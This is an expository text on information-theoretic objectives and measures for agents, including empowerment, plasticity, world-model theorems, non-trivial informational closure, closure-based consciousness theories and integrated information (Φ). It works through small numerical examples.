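Free energy penalises a poor belief for as long as the agent holds it. In the earlier example of a glance at a door, an agent that updated its belief had a lower free energy than one that ignored the glance. R is 0 while the reading is available. When the agent looks away, its belief becomes the prior for the next step, and R rises to 0.53 bits. But free energy compares beliefs with the agent's own model, which may be wrong. An agent that wrongly thought its glances were worthless would minimise free energy by keeping its old belief, and its R would stay at 0. In some experiments, the internal states of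 active inference agents have also diverged from their observations.

*A unified strategy for implementing curiosity and empowerment driven reinforcement learning* (Magrans de Abril and Kanai, 2018) sorts intrinsic rewards by the direction of information flow. Curiosity favours flow from the environment to the agent, and empowerment favours the reverse. Both rewards use the same forward model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. The curiosity reward is the model's prediction error, minus a weighted error from a second model that also has access to the agent's next action. The empowerment reward is the spread of the forward model's predictions over random actions, minus its error for the action the agent actually takes. The two objectives can therefore rely on the same knowledge of the environment despite favouring opposite flows. Here curiosity does more to produce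 that knowledge, because the empowerment calculation assumes that the forward model is already known.

### Codes for place and time

The most direct use of the reward route is to make information flow the whole objective. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2007) did this in *Representations of Space and Time in the Maximization of Information Flow*, using agents in a simple virtual world. The agents' controllers were finite-state machines, which have a limited number of memory states and a table of rules for moving between them. Selecting controllers for the greatest information flow through the perception-action loop organised both their behaviour and their internal processing, and the controllers developed implicit representations of space and time. A memory state represents time in this sense if it indicates how many steps have passed, even if no part of the controller is a clock.

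Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's *Organization of the Information Flow in the Perception-Action Loop of Evolved Agents* (2004) describes a forerunner that shows how such codes for place can arise. A source at the centre of an infinite grid emits a signal that weakens with distance. The agent starts at a random position in a square around the source. At each step, it senses only which of the four neighbouring cells has the strongest signal, and moves to one of the four. Its fitness is the mutual information between its starting position and its memory state at the end of the run. In a 5 × 5 square, the starting position has an entropy of log₂ 25 ≈ 4.64 bits, but a controller with four memory states can retain at most 2 bits.

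Controllers that chose their own moves captured clearly more information than controllers that had to follow the signal to its source. An agent's moves determine which readings it gets next, so it can move in ways that reveal more about where it started. In a larger 11 × 11 square, some controllers' memory states encoded position as independent features after 15 steps. One controller with eight memory states recorded whether it had started in the northern or southern half, and whether its starting cell would be black or white on a chessboard. The fitness score did not specify either feature.

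These codes describe where the agent started, which may not help it decide what to do next. The agent also could not calculate its score, because it had no access to its true starting position. Klyubin and colleagues wrote that the objective "can only be measured externally" and was therefore unsuitable for an autonomous robot. They were already looking for a function that an agent could evaluate from information available to it, and they published empowerment the following year. An agent can estimate empowerment from its own actions and readings, but empowerment does not directly reward encoding.

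### Plasticity

Plasticity, as Abel and colleagues define it, measures the influence of readings on actions without looking inside the agent. Ordinary directed information covers two sequences of equal length from the first step onwards. To study an agent at any stage of its learning, they introduce generalised directed information, which can start and stop anywhere. Write S[a:b] for the readings from step a to step b. The flow from these readings to the actions from step c to step d is

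I(S[a:b] → A[c:d]) = Σᵢ I(S[a:min(b,i−1)]; Aᵢ | S[1:a−1], A[1:i−1]),

where the sum runs over the actions in the second window that come after reading a. Conditioning on the readings before the first window removes some common causes, since an early reading may have influenced both a later reading and a later action.

When an agent repeats each toss of a fair coin as its next action, 3 bits of information flow from readings 4–6 to actions 5–7, and none flow from those readings to actions 8–10. An agent's plasticity is this flow of information from readings to actions in a particular environment, or the largest such flow in any of a chosen set of environments. It is zero for an agent that always does the same thing or whose actions depend only on the time or on its own past actions. A deterministic agent can have positive plasticity, as the coin-copying agent does.

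Agent and environment are formally interchangeable, so swapping their labels proves that the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, and the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. If Alice and Bob play poker, the influence of Bob's bets on Alice's play is both his empowerment and her plasticity. With more chips, Bob can make more bets and so has more ways to influence Alice. The equality also implies that if an environment does not respond to the agent's actions, and so has no plasticity, every agent in it has zero empowerment, however capable the agent is.

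The two flows also compete. By the conservation law, an agent's empowerment and plasticity over the same pair of windows add up to the information that the actions and readings share, given what came before. That information cannot exceed the entropy of either sequence. For n readings with |S| possible values and k actions with |A| possible values,

empowerment + plasticity ≤ min(n log₂|S|, k log₂|A|).

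The paper's version counts the steps from a to b as b − a, which is one too few because its windows include both ends. Over ten steps with two possible readings and two possible actions, the limit is 10 bits. The coin copier has 9 bits of plasticity and no empowerment. An agent that turns a light on or off at random and ignores the result has 10 bits of empowerment and no plasticity.

The trade-off matters most near this limit. An agent whose actions and readings share only 2 of the possible 10 bits could increase both empowerment and plasticity. The bound also applies only when both flows cover the same windows, so an agent can observe in one period and exert control in another.

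Abel and colleagues illustrate the tension with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a lever and a light. The mouse sees only the light in its own room. In the leftmost room the lever does nothing, and a hidden coin toss decides whether the light is on. In the rightmost room the mouse has complete control of the light. In between, the probability that the lever works rises from room to room, and the coin decides the rest of the time. If the mouse can set the lever to "on" or "off", the light halfway along matches its choice 75% of the time, which gives it about 0.19 bits of control per step, compared with 1 bit at the right-hand end.

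If the coin's bias drifted over time, a mouse in the rightmost room would never find out, because the light there depends only on the mouse's choices. A mouse that maximised empowerment would settle in that room and encode nothing about the coin.

The leftmost room gives the mouse the most to respond to, but the mouse is plastic only if it acts on what it sees. Plasticity and R can therefore differ. An agent that remembers the hidden card but never acts on it has an R of 1 bit and no plasticity. The coin copier is highly plastic, but its R is 0 if its sensor still shows the toss it remembers. Abel and colleagues suggest a variant of plasticity that measures the influence of readings on internal states instead of on actions, which would detect the first agent's memory of the card.

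In a deterministic environment, the agent's past actions fully determine each reading, so the readings add nothing to a record of those actions and every agent has zero plasticity. Even a robot that learned its way around a fixed maze, turning whenever it saw a wall, would have none. Abel and colleagues defend this result, arguing that such an environment could not have turned out differently, so the agent has no alternatives to respond to. They also note that an agent with limited memory may find a deterministic environment unpredictable, and that a measure based on internal states could account for this.

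Another remedy is to vary the maze. If the robot is equally likely to be in either of two mazes, its readings can reveal which one it is in, and up to 1 bit of information about the maze can reach its actions. Knowing a layout that never varies also adds nothing to R, because such a layout has no entropy. Measuring knowledge of an environment's fixed rules requires a different kind of test.

### Agents that must contain a world model

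In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues look for that knowledge in the agent's choices. They prove that an agent competent at enough goals must have learned the rules of its environment. They define a world model narrowly as an approximation, with a known limit on its error, of the probabilities p(s′|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. A representation of the present state alone, which is what R measures, does not meet this definition. Other researchers use the term more loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that it is applied to video generators, learned simulators and much else, and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model.

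Their theorem covers environments with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, where the agent sees the whole state and can reach any state from any other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest one. For every goal of depth at most n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

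The proof recovers the probabilities by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot's "forward" command works 80% of the time. A researcher asks the robot either to press a red button and then succeed at most k times in its next 20 attempts, or to press a blue button and then succeed more than k times. With k = 15, a perfect agent presses blue, because the chance of more than 15 successes is 63%. With k = 16, it presses red, because the chance of at most 16 successes is 59%. The researcher can therefore estimate the probability as 16/20, or 0.8, from the button choices alone.

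In general, the error of the recovered estimate p̂ of a probability p satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √[2p(1−p) / ((n−1)(1−δ))].

For p = 0.8 and goals of depth 101, the error is at most 0.057 for a perfect agent and 0.08 for one that succeeds half as often. Deeper goals give better estimates, so even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it meets the standard over long enough sequences. However, it can remain ignorant of rare events, because for p = 0.001 and the same depth, the permitted error is 0.0045, more than four times the probability.

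Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal that concerns only the next step without its choices placing any useful limit on the environment's transition probabilities. The wheeled robots that maximised one-step predictive information did have a model of the next step, but they needed it to calculate their reward.

An experiment tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals of every depth, so the theorem gave no guarantee for these agents. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly as 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

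Cifuentes (2026) shows in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that much simpler goals are enough. Suppose the same robot can choose between a run of successful attempts and a single failure. It prefers seven successes in a row to one failure (a 21% chance against 20%), but prefers one failure to eight successes in a row (20% against 17%). For a perfect agent, these two choices place the probability of success on each attempt between about 0.80 and 0.81.

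The original theorem assumed that the agent never acts at random. Cifuentes drops this assumption but requires δ to be below one half, because an agent that chooses between the two options by tossing a coin has at least half the best chance of success, and its choices reveal nothing. He also extends the theorem to agents that cannot see the whole state. Even if every state looked the same to the agent, it would have to know the probabilities to be optimal. After its first choice, it can achieve the goals in the proof by moving at random, without knowing where it is or whether it has succeeded. Such an agent could know the rules of its environment and still have an R of zero.

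This result depends on stating the goals in terms of true states and setting no time limit. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world. For example, if all observations are identical, the agent cannot influence them. Cifuentes also warns that the result might fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly, because wandering at random would no longer be optimal.

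Richens and colleagues claim that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one for planning. A huge table that listed the right action for every goal would also pass the test without predicting anything, so a sceptic could say that the model exists only in the researcher's reconstruction. But such a table could not be right by chance for so many goals, so whatever produced it must have had the information. Richens and colleagues contrast their result with the good regulator theorem of 1970, which is often cited as proof that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it. According to them, the theorem shows only that an agent which minimises the entropy of its environment must act deterministically. An agent can do that without a model, by taking the same action in every state.

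The world-model theorem applies to an agent with an intrinsic objective only if the objective also makes the agent competent at many goals. A controller that seeks empowerment by balancing a pendulum has learned a single behaviour, and its choices may reveal little about the rest of its environment. Agents that learn many skills come closer to meeting this condition, but DIAYN rewards skills for being distinguishable. An agent can have 16 distinguishable skills and still be unable to combine them into a long sequence on request.

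## What these objectives make an agent encode about itself

A model of the environment's transition probabilities, p(s′|s,a), contains some information about the agent because it includes the effects of the agent's actions. But "information about itself" can mean at least three things, and an agent can have one without the others.

Self-prediction is the information that the present internal state carries about the next one, I(M′;M). High self-prediction is very easy to achieve. Suppose a stone is equally likely to be lying with its flat side or its round side up, and nobody touches it. Its present position determines its next one, so it has 1 bit of self-prediction, the most that any system with two states can have.

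Body knowledge is information about what the agent's actions and body do. A robot has it if its internal state records that its left wheel slips. In the perception-action loop, the slipping is part of the environment E, so this knowledge enters the formulas in the same way as knowledge that a door is locked.

A self-model represents the agent as one thing among others. Suppose a screen shows three dots, and the agent's commands move one of them. An agent that works out which dot is its own gains log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of information. A fuller self-model would also predict what that dot will do next, as it does for the other two, which requires information about the agent's own policy. Knowing how its body responds to commands isn't enough, because a table of p(s′|s,a) lists the results of every action but not which one the agent tends to take.

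### Informational closure

A system's ability to predict itself is more significant when the system also carries information about its surroundings. In 2006, Nils Bertschinger, Eckehard Olbrich, Nihat Ay and Jürgen Jost proposed a way to measure the two together. They started from the information flow into the system, I(M′;E|M), which is how much the environment E helps predict the system's next state M′ when its present state M is already known. When this flow is zero, the system is informationally closed.

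*A Systems-Theoretical Formalization of Closed Systems* (2023) distinguishes functional closure, in which no information crosses the system's boundary, from informational closure, which excludes only information that is new to the system.

The stone is closed for the trivial reason that its position has nothing to do with its surroundings. To exclude such cases, Bertschinger and his co-authors defined non-trivial informational closure, or NTIC:

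NTIC = I(M′;E) − I(M′;E|M).

It is high when the environment predicts the system's next state but the system already has that information. A second form follows from the chain rule, which allows the information that M and E jointly carry about M′ to be added up in either order:

I(M′;M,E) = I(M′;M) + I(M′;E|M) = I(M′;E) + I(M′;M|E).

Moving the two conditional terms to opposite sides gives

I(M′;E) − I(M′;E|M) = I(M′;M) − I(M′;M|E).

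The right-hand side is self-prediction minus the part that remains once the environment is known. NTIC is therefore large when the system can predict itself and the same prediction could be made from the environment. It also equals I(M;E) − I(M;E|M′), so it cannot exceed the information that the system's present state carries about the environment.

The table compares the stone with four one-bit memories. Two of the memories face a lamp that alternates between on and off, starting in a random state. All figures are in bits.

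| System | I(M′;M) | I(M′;E) | I(M′;E\|M) | NTIC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Undisturbed stone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Memory that alternates in step with the lamp | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Memory that copies the lamp, with 10% errors | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Memory that copies a fresh coin toss | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Memory that records whether its last value differed from a fresh coin toss | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

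The alternating memory's current state predicts its next state because the memory changes by the same rule as the lamp. The same bit therefore carries information about both the world and the memory's own future. In the last row, the new memory is the exclusive-or of the old memory and the toss. Neither input alone gives any information about the new memory, but together they determine it, so the score is negative.

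### Modelling, copying and imposing

A memory that copied the lamp without errors would also score 1 bit. In *Information Closure Theory of Consciousness*, Chang, Biehl and colleagues (2020) call this passive adaptation, as opposed to modelling, and credit the distinction to the 2006 paper. An observer couldn't tell the two memories apart just by watching them, but could by flipping each one by hand. The copying memory would match the lamp again at its next reading, while the alternating memory would stay out of step.

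The copier and the alternating memory also differ when the sensor is noisy. If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, the copier's score drops to 0.32 bits and the copier is no longer closed, while the alternating memory can ignore the sensor and still score 1 bit. R, the information that memory adds to the current sensor reading, is then 0.47 bits for the alternating memory and 0 for the copier. Chang and colleagues argue more generally that modelling can work better than copying whenever the environment is more predictable than the agent's observations of it.

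A system can also get a high score by imposing a pattern on the world. Suppose an agent's memory holds a random bit that never changes, and the agent sets a lamp to match it. The lamp then predicts the memory's next state but adds no information beyond what the memory's current state already gives, so NTIC is 1 bit, although the agent has learned nothing from its surroundings.

Masumori and Ikegami (2023) report in *Spiking neural networks produce informational closure by stimulus avoidance* that simulated networks of spiking neurons became informationally closed by avoiding stimuli. Low information flow into a system may therefore mean that the system has learned to predict its surroundings or to keep them from affecting it.

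### Autonomy and individuality

When the agent sets its own lamp, it is unclear whether to attribute the pattern they share to the agent or to the environment. In a 2006 working paper, Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues proposed measuring a system's autonomy by the information that its present state carries about its next one, given the history of the environment. According to *Autonomy* (2008), the published version, this works well when the system cannot influence the environment. The alternating memory then scores 0, because the lamp accounts for everything it does. But the agent that controls its lamp also scores 0, because the lamp reveals what is in the agent's memory. For a system with full control, Ay and colleagues recommended in the working paper leaving the environment out. The measure is then plain self-prediction, and this agent scores 1 bit.

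*The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) calls these two measures A and A*, and points out that A* − A = NTIC. Non-trivial closure is thus the difference in a system's measured autonomy between attributing shared regularities to the system and attributing them to the environment, and the formula cannot determine which attribution is correct.

Krakauer and colleagues wanted to find individuals in data without deciding beforehand what an individual looks like, so that visitors to another planet could pick out its living things. This might also help on Earth with cases like ant colonies and viruses, since most worker ants don't reproduce and a virus can't complete its life cycle without a host cell. In their account, individuality comes in degrees, and individuals can contain other individuals.

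Their procedure starts with a few variables as the system, treats the rest as its environment, and moves variables across the boundary one at a time. A move is justified if self-prediction rises and the flow of information from the environment falls. Suppose two units, X and Y, each hold a random bit and swap values at every step. X alone has no self-prediction and receives 1 bit from its environment. X and Y together have 2 bits of self-prediction and receive nothing from their environment, so the boundary belongs around the pair.

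Both conditions are necessary. Krakauer and colleagues prove that enlarging a system never lowers either measure of autonomy, and adding the undisturbed stone to the pair would raise self-prediction from 2 bits to 3. The stone is excluded only because it does not reduce the inflow. They acknowledge that the result also depends on the time scale and on which variables are measured.

Their interpretation of NTIC is less convincing. They expect it to be high when an individual and its environment have "complex synergistic relationships", and suggest that it suits colonies and communities. But in the exclusive-or, which they give as the standard example of synergy, A* is smaller than A, so NTIC is negative. High NTIC indicates that system and environment carry the same information about what comes next, not that each supplies something the other lacks.

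### A learner that never closes

The 2006 paper also proposed NTIC as an abstract notion of modelling that would not require identifying a particular structure in the system as its model. Biehl and Kanai (2020), in *Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter*, tested this idea on a system that clearly learns. The system observes repeated random draws and keeps a count of each outcome, which is all that exact Bayesian updating requires in this case.

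They first measured NTIC using every past observation instead of only the latest. The score is the entropy of the counts minus the entropy of a single observation. For a fair coin, it is 0 after one toss, 0.5 bits after two and about 3.4 after a hundred, and it keeps growing. But the learner never becomes closed, because each toss still brings 1 bit it could not have predicted.

With only the latest observation, the score is never positive. It is −0.5 bits after two tosses and approaches −1 as the counts grow. The new counts alone reveal little about the last toss, but the old and new counts together reveal it completely, much as in the exclusive-or. The one-step formula therefore gives an ideal learner a negative score when its observations are random.

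The one-step score for a particular history leaves out the prior, so it doesn't indicate how much the learner's beliefs changed, although Biehl and Kanai had hoped it might at least do so. If a learner starts as if it had seen one head and one tail, its beliefs will change much more than if it starts as if it had seen a thousand of each, but the same tosses give the same score in both cases.

They also note that the counter's dynamics don't refer to beliefs, so describing it as a model is "just an interpretation". If that is true of a system built to perform Bayesian inference, a closure score alone can't establish that an agent has a model of itself.

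### From closure to consciousness

Chang and colleagues based a theory of consciousness on NTIC. They observe that people are unaware of the activity of single neurons, which is noisy, but are aware of something more stable. To explain this, they propose that consciousness belongs to a coarse-grained process, in which each state groups together many detailed states of the brain.

Biehl, Salge and Polani (2014), in *Towards designing artificial universes for artificial agents under interaction closure*, studied closure between levels of description. A coarse process Y is weakly closed if knowing the detailed state X doesn't improve a prediction of Y's next state from its current one, so that I(Y′;X|Y) = 0. It is strongly closed if even knowing the next detailed state doesn't improve the prediction, so that I(Y′;X′|Y) = 0. For example, a universe with four states might jump at random from 1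 or 2 to either 3 or 4, and then back to either 1 or 2. The next detailed state is unpredictable, but the pair it belongs to alternates, so the coarse process that tracks the pair is closed in both senses. If the next detailed state determines the next coarse state, strong closure means that the coarse process is deterministic.

Chang and colleagues propose that a process is conscious if and only if it is closed with respect to the whole universe, as in weak closure, and has positive NTIC with respect to its environment. In their theory, the state of the process is the content of consciousness, and the amount of NTIC is the level of consciousness. The theory would explain why reflexes involve little or no experience, since a noisy sensory signal drives them from outside. It also implies that richer environments allow higher levels of consciousness, because NTIC cannot exceed the information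 the system carries about its environment.

The conditions are easy to meet. The one-bit memory that alternates with a lamp satisfies them, and Chang and colleagues accept that a purely feedforward network, which has no internal loops, could be conscious if its sensors were noiseless. They also list several problems with the theory. It does not determine a unique environment for a given process, so the same process may have several levels of consciousness. Finding the right coarse-graining requires searching an unlimited number of candidates. They could point to only two relevant studies as evidence, both of salamander retinas, which found that groups of cells carried information about future stimuli and about their own future activity.

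The most serious problem Chang and colleagues mention concerns individuality. Suppose two memories each alternate in step with a separate lamp, and neither pair affects the other. Each memory has an NTIC of 1 bit, and together they have 2 bits. The theory does not determine whether this is one larger consciousness or two smaller ones. Chang and colleagues suggest that a notion of integration might solve this. An agent's M can therefore be closed, informative about the world and good at predicting itself even if its parts don't interact.

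### What each objective rewards

One-step predictive information, I(S;S′), doesn't distinguish between the agent's own movements and events outside it. Suppose a robot's sensor reading combines the position of a joint, which the robot swings back and forth, with a coin toss seen through a camera. The predictive information is 1 bit, all of it from the joint. If the controller began choosing the joint's position at random, it would fall to 0, so the reward depends on what the controller does. In Zahedi, Ay and Der's experiments with chains of wheeled robots, each robot used its own policy table to calculate predictive information, but only in order to adjust the policy. It had no representation of itself as one robot among others in the chain.

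To calculate its empowerment, an agent needs to know what its body can do, but not how its controller chooses actions. Suppose a robot has four commands that take it to four different places, so its empowerment is 2 bits. If a motor fails and two of the commands now have the same result, empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, and a robot that tracks its empowerment has to register the fault. But empowerment doesn't depend on which commands the robot tends to use, so the robot could know its empowerment exactly without being able to predict its own next action.

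The learned version of empowerment gives an agent some incentive to locate itself in the image. A network that infers actions from their results has to identify which of the three dots the agent moves. But it would treat a remote-controlled toy the same way, because the score depends on what the agent controls, whether or not that is part of its body.

An information-gain reward values information about the agent's body the same as any other information. If a robot assigns equal probability to its left wheel slipping or gripping, a test that settles the question earns 1 bit, the same as for any other question with two equally likely answers. A free-energy objective can give the body more weight if someone has given the agent preferences about its body. For example, an agent that prefers to be fed has a reason to keep track of its hunger.

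Of the agents discussed so far, only Self-AIXI has an explicit model for predicting its own future actions. Its designers built that model in, so no intrinsic objective led the agent to develop it.

### Curiosity and empowerment as opposite flows

The 2018 proposal by Magrans de Abril and Kanai, which treats curiosity and empowerment as opposite flows of information, comes closer to rewarding information about the controller. They define the curiosity reward as

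I(S′;A′|S,A) = H(S′|S,A) − H(S′|S,A,A′),

where S is the state the agent observes. This is how much the agent's next action reveals about the state it has just reached. Suppose a step forward leads to a wall or an open corridor with equal probability. If the agent always turns at a wall and walks on in a corridor, its next action reveals which it found, and the reward is 1 bit. If it walks on regardless, the reward is 0.

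In practice they replaced the two entropies with the errors of their forward model and of a second model that also uses the agent's next action. The second model can outperform an accurate forward model only by using how the agent responds to what it sees, so this model has to encode something about the agent's controller.

The experiments are a weak test of this idea. The agent moved deterministically through a square space, 40 units on each side, divided into three rooms, and could sense its exact position. Its position and action therefore determined its next position, so the true value of I(S′;A′|S,A) was zero everywhere. Any reward came from errors the models had not yet learned to avoid. The formula also gives the second model's error a weight of 1, but a weight of 7 produced the most accurate forward model.

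With that weight, and half of its actions chosen at random, the agent lingered near the doors, where movement was hardest to predict. Its forward model reached a mean squared error of 0.87 after 150,000 runs of ten steps each. A purely random agent had a lower error, 0.67, but each run started in a random place, so it could cover the whole space without travelling far. Raising the share of random actions to 90% lowered the curious agent's error to 0.55. When every run started in the bottom room, the random agent reached the top room about 145 times, far less often than the curious agent did at any weight.

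The researchers then used the forward model from the 90% run to calculate an empowerment reward for a second agent, which also settled near the doors. This reward measures how much outcomes vary across random actions, but how predictable they are under the agent's actual policy. The score therefore depends on the controller again, but its two terms no longer describe the same channel. Variation is also measured as a distance rather than an entropy, so two outcomes far apart can score higher than ten close together.

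Magrans de Abril and Kanai wanted eventually to build an agent that could sense the strength of both flows and act on that information. Such an agent would have a running measure of how much it was influencing its surroundings and how much they were influencing it. Neither reward requires the agent to represent these quantities. They left the controller that would balance the two drives to future work.

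## Measures of integrated information

A pair of memory cells has 2 bits of self-prediction whether each cell keeps its own random bit or the two swap bits at every step, but the cells affect each other only when they swap. Measures of integrated information are meant to distinguish these cases. Most of them derive from integrated information theory (IIT), a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his co-workers have revised repeatedly since the early 2000s. They are usually written Φ (phi), but they are different quantities and can give different results for the same system.

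### Cutting a system into parts

*Improved Measures of Integrated Information* (Tegmark, 2016) describes the procedure most of these measures follow. A researcher imagines a cut that divides the system into parts, works out how the system would behave if nothing crossed the cut, and measures how far this differs from its real behaviour. The researcher then tries other cuts and keeps the smallest result. Tegmark calls the cut that gives this result the "cruelest cut".

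Keeping the smallest result stops a system from scoring well when only some of its parts interact. Suppose two cells swap bits and a third keeps its own. A cut between the swapping cells loses 2 bits, but separating the third cell loses nothing, so the three cells together score 0. *Integrated information increases with fitness in the evolution of animats* (Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues, 2011) therefore also looks for the main complex, the group of units with the highest Φ. In one example, a network of seven logic gates has a Φ of 0.27 bits, but five of the gates taken alone have a Φ of 1.33 bits.

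Measures of integrated information differ in where they cut the system, how they measure the difference the cut makes, and which probabilities they use. Tegmark's classification allows 5 × 12 × 7 = 420 combinations of these choices, but only a handful meet a few basic requirements, and some of those are identical.

| Measure | Cut | Difference | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-information | Between all units, at one moment | Extra entropy when units are treated separately | Observed |
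| Whole-minus-sum Φ | Any, usually the weakest link | Information lost about the next state | Observed |
| Φ-atomic | Between all units | Added uncertainty about the previous state | Observed |
| Φ_T | All influences of one unit on another | Divergence from the nearest system without them | Observed |
| Φ in IIT 3.0 | Weakest link, cut in one direction | How far probability has to move | All earlier states equally likely |
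| Φ in IIT 4.0 | Weakest link | Largest weighted change for any one state | All earlier states equally likely |

The choice of probabilities can matter as much as the formula. If two cells that swap states both start at 0, they stay at 0. Φ is then 0 when calculated from the observed states, but 2 bits when all four possible states are assumed to be equally likely. Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, write that using observed probabilities produces a measure "not of mechanism, but of dynamics". They add that assuming maximum entropy instead is often impossible, because a continuous variable with no fixed limits has no unique maximum-entropy distribution.

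Cuts into unequal parts are hard to compare because a single unit can share only a little information with the rest, so a search for the smallest loss would nearly always split off one unit. Edlund and colleagues therefore choose the cut by dividing each loss by the size of the smallest part (and by the number of parts minus one), but report the undivided loss as Φ. Suppose splitting six binary units down the middle loses 1.5 bits, and splitting off one unit loses 0.8. The adjusted losses are 1.5/3 = 0.5 and 0.8/1 = 0.8, so they would choose the middle cut and report 1.5 bits. If the second loss were just above 0.5 and a slight change in the wiring took it just below, the reported Φ would drop from 1.5 bits to about 0.5. Mediano and his co-authors avoided this instability by comparing only cuts into equal halves.

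### Multi-information, Φ-atomic and Φ_T

Multi-information measures how strongly the units of a network are correlated at one moment:

Σᵢ H(Xᵢ) − H(X).

Three copies of one coin toss have a multi-information of 3 − 1 = 2 bits. Multi-information does not distinguish units that affect each other from units that have a common cause. Langer, van Oostrum and Ay (2024), in *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework*, apply it to variables from two successive time steps, so their version also includes dependence over time.

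Whole-minus-sum Φ compares the information that a whole network carries forward with the information that its parts carry forward on their own:

Φ = I(X;X′) − Σᵢ I(Xᵢ;Xᵢ′).

Here Xᵢ is one of the parts, either a single unit or a group. The first term is the one-step predictive information of the network's own states.

Φ-atomic makes each unit its own part and measures uncertainty about the past instead of lost information:

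Φ-atomic = Σᵢ H(Xᵢ|Xᵢ′) − H(X|X′).

Φ-atomic equals whole-minus-sum Φ for the cut that separates every cell, plus the multi-information. Schossau and colleagues use it because it requires no search over cuts, and they call it a very good approximation to the version that searches for the weakest cut. It is an upper bound on that version, because finer cuts never lower this kind of score. The bound can be loose. If two cells swap bits and a third keeps its own, Φ-atomic is 2 bits, although the weakest cut, which separates the third cell from the pair, loses no information.

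Carlotta Langer and Nihat Ay proposed Φ_T in 2020. Their cut removes every influence of one unit on another but leaves each unit's influence on itself. Φ_T is the divergence of the real system from the closest system of that kind, which works out as

Φ_T = Σᵢ I(Xᵢ′; X₋ᵢ | Xᵢ, W),

where X₋ᵢ stands for all the units except i, and W for influences from outside the network. Each term is what the other units add to a prediction of unit i. The derivation assumes that units update independently of one another once the previous state and the outside influences are fixed.

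The table applies these formulas to four two-cell systems. Random cell values are fair coin tosses, and every state that can occur is equally likely. All figures are in bits.

| System | Multi-information | Whole-minus-sum Φ | Φ-atomic | Φ_T |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Each cell keeps its own value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The cells swap values | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One cell is random, and the other copies its last value | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
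| Two identical cells keep their value | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

When two binary cells swap values, their joint state determines the next joint state, which gives I(X;X′) = 2 bits, but neither cell's value helps predict its own next value. When one cell copies the other, the next state retains only the copied bit.

Φ-atomic and Φ_T agree in all four cases because the two formulas are equal when a network's statistics do not drift, nothing influences it from outside, and its units update independently. They differ when units receive the same noise. If both cells copy the same fresh coin toss at every step, neither affects the other, so Φ_T is 0, but Φ-atomic is 1 bit because the cells are correlated. Wiring two units in an animat's brain to the same noisy sensor could therefore be enough to raise its Φ-atomic.

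Φ_T has a different flaw. It can exceed the total information the network carries forward. If two cells hold independent random bits and both are updated to the exclusive-or of those bits, the new state contains only 1 bit of information about the old one. But predicting either cell's new value also requires the other's old value, so Φ_T counts that 1 bit twice and equals 2 bits.

### Negative integration

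Two identical cells that each keep their value carry forward one bit in total. Each cell also carries that bit on its own, so the formula subtracts it twice, which gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The two independent cells score 0, although they follow the same rule and differ only in their starting states.

Many researchers reject whole-minus-sum Φ because it can be negative, and a system can hardly be less than unintegrated. Mediano, Seth and Barrett suggest reading it as a balance between the whole's advantage in predicting its future and the information duplicated across its parts. A positive value means that the whole predicts its future better than the parts do separately. When the value is negative, the whole may still have some advantage, but the duplicated information outweighs it.

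### The Φ of IIT 3.0 and 4.0

Whole-minus-sum Φ and Φ-atomic grew out of the 2008 version of IIT. Versions 3.0 (2014) and 4.0 (2023) start from axioms about conscious experience and use much more complex calculations. Both versions assign a value to a network in one particular state, whereas the simpler measures average over states.

In IIT 3.0, a researcher examines every group of units for its causal role in the network's past and future. Groups whose role cannot be reduced to that of smaller parts are called concepts. Φ is the distance between the network's full set of concepts and the set that remains after the least damaging one-way cut. This distance is a form of the earth mover's distance, which multiplies the amount of probability moved by how far it moves.

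IIT 4.0 replaces this distance with the intrinsic difference,

max over x of p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)],

which takes the largest single term where the Kullback-Leibler divergence adds up all of them. If an agent's probability that a door is locked rises from 50% to 90%, the intrinsic difference is 0.9 × log₂ 1.8, or about 0.76 bits, compared with a divergence of 0.53 bits. Groups with an irreducible causal role are now called distinctions, and relations describe how distinctions overlap. Φ adds up the scores of all the distinctions and relations. A separate quantity, system phi, scores the network as one unit by its weakest cut.

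### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

A negative Φ shows that a single number can mix effects that pull in opposite directions. Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, separates them. It splits the information that two sources give about a target Y into four parts:

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn.

Redundant information is available from either source, unique information from only one of them, and synergistic information only from the two together. *Greater than the parts* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2022) uses eyesight as an example. A person who closes either eye still sees colour, so information about colour is redundant. They lose the depth perception that comes from combining both views, so that information is synergistic.

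Mutual information does not determine the four parts. I(X₁;Y) equals Red + Un₁ and I(X₂;Y) equals Red + Un₂. Together with the equation for the total, these give three equations for four unknowns. Researchers must therefore add a rule for redundancy, and they have proposed several that conflict. A common choice, minimum mutual information, sets the redundancy to the smaller of I(X₁;Y) and I(X₂;Y).

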